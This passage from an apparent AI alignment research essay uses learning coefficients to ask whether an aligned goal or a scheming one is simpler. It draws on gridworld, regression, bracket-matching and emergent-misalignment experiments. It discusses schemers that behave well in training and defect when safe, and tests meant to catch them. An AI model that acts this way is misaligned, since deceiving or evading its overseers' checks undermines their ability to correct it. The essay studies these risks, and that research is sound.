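The estimates come from 25 runs, 23 of which went through all three policies. The gap between the corner policy and the cheese policy is large compared with the variation. If the coefficients are independent and normally distributed, a corner network would have a higher coefficient than a cheese network in only about 2% of pairs. Elliott and colleagues also checked that the coefficient isn't a linear function of performance, but it could still be a nonlinear one.

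The corner policy isn't scheming, because the mouse is unaware that it is in training. In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith would compare the simplest goals in four classes of model: those that pursue the specified goal, those that pursue a different goal that happens to earn full reward in training, those that pursue reward itself, and schemers. A mouse trained only with the cheese in the corner would belong to the second class if it learned to seek the corner. So even a reliable ranking of aligned and deceptive goals would leave out the second and third classes, in which training has also gone wrong.

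In every run, the coefficient gradually fell after the mouse had learned the cheese policy, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD finding simpler representations of the same policy. The sampler may also have contributed, because its settings stayed fixed while the weights kept growing, though only by about 10%.

Even if SGD did find simpler representations, the coefficient is a property of a particular setting of the parameters, not of the policy or its goal. One could define the policy's own complexity as the lowest coefficient among all the settings that implement it, because the settings with the lowest coefficient fill most of the volume when the tolerance is small. But a trained network gives only an upper bound on that minimum, and two upper bounds can't show which policy is simpler. Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem. A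 schemer could have a lower coefficient than an aligned model just because it had trained for longer.

### How long a simpler but worse policy can last

The volume law suggests why a learner might keep the corner policy for a while. An idealised learner starts with some probability on every parameter setting. After n episodes, it has multiplied each setting's probability by exp(−nG), where G is the setting's regret, the average reward of the best policy minus the average reward of the setting's policy.

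Near a solution with regret G, only settings whose regret is within about 1/n of G keep much of their probability. By the volume law, these settings fill a volume of roughly c n^(−λ), so the total probability of the region is proportional to exp(−nG) c n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this quantity is the free energy:

F = nG + λ log n + smaller terms.

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Let δG be the extra regret of the corner policy and δλ the extra complexity of the cheese policy. The corner policy is then more probable as long as n δG < δλ log n, and the switch comes when

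n/log n = δλ/δG.

Here δλ is 328.7 − 126.2 = 202.5. With an assumed regret gap of 0.01, the right-hand side is 20,250, which makes n about 252,000 trajectories, or complete episodes. A smaller gap delays the switch:

| Regret gap δG | Episodes before the cheese policy becomes more probable |
|---|---|
| 0.37 | 4,600 |
| 0.1 | 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 252,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.0 million |
| 0 | Never |

The first row uses the approximate gap in the experiment itself, which one can calculate by checking every starting position. When the cheese can be anywhere, the corner policy misses it 71% of the time.

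Elliott and colleagues prove the formula for reinforcement learning, but only for the idealised learner. Nobody has worked out exactly how that learner relates to SGD, which changes one setting of the parameters step by step and can't compare distant regions. In their example run, the agent was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates. Each update was calculated from a batch of episodes, so the agent had probably trained on far more than 4,600 episodes by then. The formula also depends on the unit of reward. Setting the reward for the cheese to 10 instead of 1 would multiply δG by ten and make the switch happen earlier, even though the order of the policies and their coefficients would stay the same.

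The timing of the earlier switch, from the blind policy to the corner policy, gives the formula mixed support. Over a range of settings, the number of updates before this switch was close to

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

where α is the share of episodes in which the cheese can be anywhere. Raising γ from 0.97 to 0.98 therefore delays the switch by about 250 updates. The formula predicts a delay, because slow routes cost less when γ is closer to 1, which makes the regret gap smaller. But raising α by 0.1 also delays the switch, by about 70 updates, although Elliott and colleagues argue that a higher α increases the incentive to leave the blind policy.

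### When the regret gap is zero

A schemer that always cooperates in training gets as much reward as an aligned model, so δG is zero. The two then differ only in the complexity term and the smaller terms, and more training of the same kind increases the advantage of the simpler one. If the smaller terms cancel, the simpler model is n^δλ times as probable as the other.

This factor grows quickly. After a million episodes, a difference of 1/2, the contribution of one parameter in a regular model, makes the simpler solution 1,000 times as probable. A difference of 25, or 50 such parameters, makes it 10¹⁵⁰ times as probable. So the idealised learner would decisively favour a solution that uses 50 fewer parameters, even in a model with a trillion.

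However, the smaller terms may not cancel. They include the constant c from the volume law and the probability the learner initially gave each region. Suppose two solutions have the same coefficient, but one requires 1,000 of its parameters to be 10% more precise. Its volume is then smaller by a factor of about 10⁴¹. After a million episodes, that has the same effect as a difference of about 7 in the coefficient. So when coefficients are close, ranking solutions correctly by coefficient may not rank them correctly by probability.

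The same arithmetic suggests that a small regret gap could cancel a schemer's advantage. After a million episodes, a gap of 0.00035 offsets a difference of 25 in the coefficient. Developers could create such a gap by catching the schemer once in about 2,900 episodes and deducting one unit of reward each time. They would need test situations that the schemer mistakes for real opportunities to defect.

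Elliott and colleagues tested a case close to equal reward by re-estimating the coefficients using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the corner policy and the cheese policy both have zero regret. The switch between the policies was still often visible as a spike or a sudden change of slope in the coefficient, so the estimator can respond to a change that doesn't affect the reward. But the estimates varied much more, both within runs and between them. The clear order in the first table therefore depends partly on episodes in which the two policies earn different rewards, and the order is likely to be less clear for two goals that perform equally well on all the training data.

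### General and specialised solutions to regression

The order of two solutions can also depend on the training data. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences of 16 examples. Each example has eight random numbers and an answer, which is their weighted sum plus noise. The eight weights, called the task, stay the same throughout a sequence, and the network has to predict each answer from the examples before it. Each training sequence uses a task from a fixed set of M tasks.

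Two solutions do well:

- The general solution, ridge regression, estimates the weights from the examples alone and works for any task.
- The specialised solution stores the M training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far. It is more accurate on the training tasks and less accurate on others.

Carroll and colleagues used transformers with 2.65 million parameters and varied M from 1 to 32,768.

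| Training tasks | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Up to 8 | The specialised solution, more or less directly |
| 16 to 128 | Something close to the general solution, then the specialised one |
| 182 and 256 | Something between the two |
| 362 or more | The general solution, which it kept |

They then estimated the learning coefficients of the fully trained networks. The specialised solution's coefficient rose with M, which makes sense because storing 4 tasks takes 32 numbers and storing 128 takes 1,024. It overtook the general solution's coefficient at around the point where networks began to learn the general solution first. The specialised solution was therefore the simpler of the two only when there were few tasks. Similarly, an aligned goal could be simpler than a deceptive one under one training set and more complex under another.

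The free energy formula explains the middle of the table well. The specialised solution has a lower loss but a higher coefficient, so the networks should learn the general solution first and then switch to the specialised one. The formula fails for the largest values of M. The specialised solution still has a slightly lower loss there, so the networks should eventually switch to it, but they never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity or needed more training, or that SGD may differ from the idealised learner in this respect. They also can't explain why the coefficient of the specialised solution stopped rising above 32 tasks, though the networks may have only partly approximated that solution.

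The two solutions aren't compared at equal loss either, since one always fits the training tasks better. The coefficients also come from networks trained on different data, because each network ended with only one of the solutions.

### Two rules for matching brackets

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, studied two solutions with equal training accuracy. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested strings of up to 40 brackets, in which every closing bracket is paired with an earlier opening bracket. A simpler-sounding rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The string ")(" passes the second rule but not the first. The training set contained no such strings, so a network could follow either rule without making a training error.

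The excluded strings then show which rule a network has learned, because the nested rule rejects all of them and the counting rule accepts all of them. In an earlier study with the same design, most networks had fallen into one group or the other. Wang and Murfet used networks from both groups to find out which training strings affected each rule's learning coefficient:

1. They took the three networks with the highest accuracy on the excluded strings and the three with the lowest.
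2. For each of 1,024 training strings, they estimated how much each network's coefficient would change if the string had more weight in training.
3. They looked for strings that would raise the coefficient of one rule more than that of the other. Strings that were nested except for two extra closing brackets, such as "()))", did this for the nested rule. Strings whose counts differed by two, and in which closing brackets were mostly ahead, did it for the counting rule.
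4. They generated many more strings of each type, put them in place of other incorrect strings, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the training set.

| Training set | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.004 |
| More strings with almost equal counts | 0.497 |

Both rules reject every string that Wang and Murfet added, so the change gave neither rule an advantage in accuracy. As planned, the coefficient rose substantially for networks that followed the nested rule and hardly changed for the others on the version with more almost-nested strings. All 100 new networks learned the counting rule.

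They meant the other version to raise the coefficient of the counting rule. Instead, the coefficients of both groups fell, but the nested group's fell much further. The nested rule still became simpler relative to the counting rule, and more networks learned it.

Of these comparisons, this one gives the best evidence that complexity affects which of two equally accurate solutions training reaches, because the experimenters changed the complexity and observed the result. But the added strings also altered every step of training, so they might have made the nested rule harder to find regardless of its coefficient. In addition, the theory covers only very small changes to the data, while the almost-nested strings replaced nearly a fifth of the training set.

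Wang and Murfet suggest, as future work, that developers could use the method to make undesirable solutions more complex. The first step is a serious obstacle for schemers, because the method starts from networks of both kinds and needs a test that separates them.

### Broad and narrow misalignment

Language models provide a comparison closer to alignment. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. A model fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice could become harmful only when the subject is medicine, or harmful in general, and both would fit the training data.

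*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) repeated one such fine-tuning with different learning schedules to look for the narrow outcome. It found no strong case of a run that fitted the training data at least as well and stayed better aligned on other questions. This suggests that training favours the broad solution, but it doesn't show that the broad solution is simpler. There may be a narrow solution with equal loss that none of these schedules could reach. Comparing the complexity of the two solutions would require a narrowly misaligned model that fits the data equally well.

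The paper also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. So the model's state before fine-tuning seems to influence which behaviour the narrow data bring out. This fits the view that the relevant quantity is a goal's conditional complexity, given what the model has already learned.

### What a ranking would require

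To rank an aligned goal against a deceptive one, researchers would need four things:

- Models of both kinds that have the same architecture, starting checkpoint and amount of training.
- Equal loss on the training data, since the free energy formula otherwise mixes complexity with performance.
- A measure restricted to the goal, so that differences elsewhere in the network don't hide the result.
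- A margin of error smaller than the difference between the goals.

The published comparisons meet only some of the first three:

| Comparison | Matched models | Equal training performance | Restricted to a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner and cheese policies | Partly, as stages of the same runs | No | No |
| General and specialised regression | No, trained on different tasks | No | No |
| Nested and counting rules | Yes | Yes | No |
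| Broad and narrow misalignment | No narrow model at equal loss | – | No |

The bracket experiment comes closest, and it avoided one problem because the experimenters planted neither rule. They could train many networks the same way and sort them afterwards by their behaviour on the excluded strings. In principle, researchers could look for schemers the same way, which would give them examples of scheming that nobody had planted. But they would again need tests that a schemer doesn't recognise, and schemers might be too rare to appear in any practical number of training runs.

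The third requirement is the hardest to meet with existing methods, because none of these small networks has a known goal component separate from the rest of its policy. The cheese policy's higher coefficient could come from detecting the cheese, from choosing a route or from linking the two, but the simplicity argument concerns only the link.

### How small a difference one could detect

In the estimate described earlier, Carlsmith allows a difference of at most about 50 bits between pointers to two goals. One can compare this with the spread of the gridworld coefficients, but a learning coefficient isn't measured in bits, and the mouse's network is tiny compared with a model that could scheme.

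There are at least two ways to convert the units. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits correspond to the difference of 25 used above. Another way is to use the code that links the coefficient with compression, which has a length of about λ log₂ n bits. With 252,000 examples, log₂ n is about 18, so 50 bits correspond to a difference of only 2.8.

An aligned model and a schemer would both perform well in training, so the spread of the cheese policy is the natural comparison. Its standard deviation is 85.2, so the difference between two independent networks has a standard deviation of about 120.

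| Difference in the coefficient | Chance that one pair comes out in the wrong order | Pairs needed for a difference of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 42% | 93 |
| 2.8 | 49% | 7,500 |

Training 93 pairs of small networks is feasible, but training 93 pairs of large language models would be extremely expensive. Averaging also removes only random variation, so the two groups' coefficients could still differ consistently by 25 for some other reason, such as a small difference in how far training had converged.

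### Where a larger difference might lie

The comparison looks more promising if the main difference comes from the extra parameters that Carlsmith thinks a schemer's reasoning may need, rather than from the goal itself. Such a difference seems especially plausible if networks don't keep their goals and planning in separate parts. If the reasoning needed 10,000 extra parameters and each added 1/2 to the coefficient, the two coefficients would differ by 5,000, which even a crude estimate could detect.

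The gridworld result partly supports this idea, since the policy that responded to more of its surroundings had the higher coefficient. A schemer has to respond to everything an aligned model responds to and also to signs that it can defect safely. But a capable aligned model may need much of the same reasoning. For example, it may have to predict what its overseers will check in order to document its work properly. A schemer could then reuse that reasoning and need little beyond it.

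Researchers would miss any such difference if they measured only the goal. They need that restricted measure to test the step of the argument that concerns goals. To find out which kind of model is simpler overall, they also need to measure the parameters that carry out the reasoning, in situations where that reasoning affects the model's behavior.

A large difference between an aligned model and one deliberately trained to scheme might still be weak evidence about schemers that arise without such training. As with planted triggers, the network might store the bad behaviour separately instead of deriving it from a goal, which would probably make scheming look more complex than it is. Scheming could also look simpler than it is if developers chose an unusually simple goal or a condition that was easy to detect.

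Researchers could test for this by producing schemers in several ways. They might train one on examples of scheming, give another a long-term goal and let it work out the strategy, and reward a third for passing checks that it can evade. If the order of the coefficients changed with the method, researchers could not use it to predict what ordinary training produces. If the order stayed the same, the result would be more convincing, although all three schemers would still have been made deliberately.
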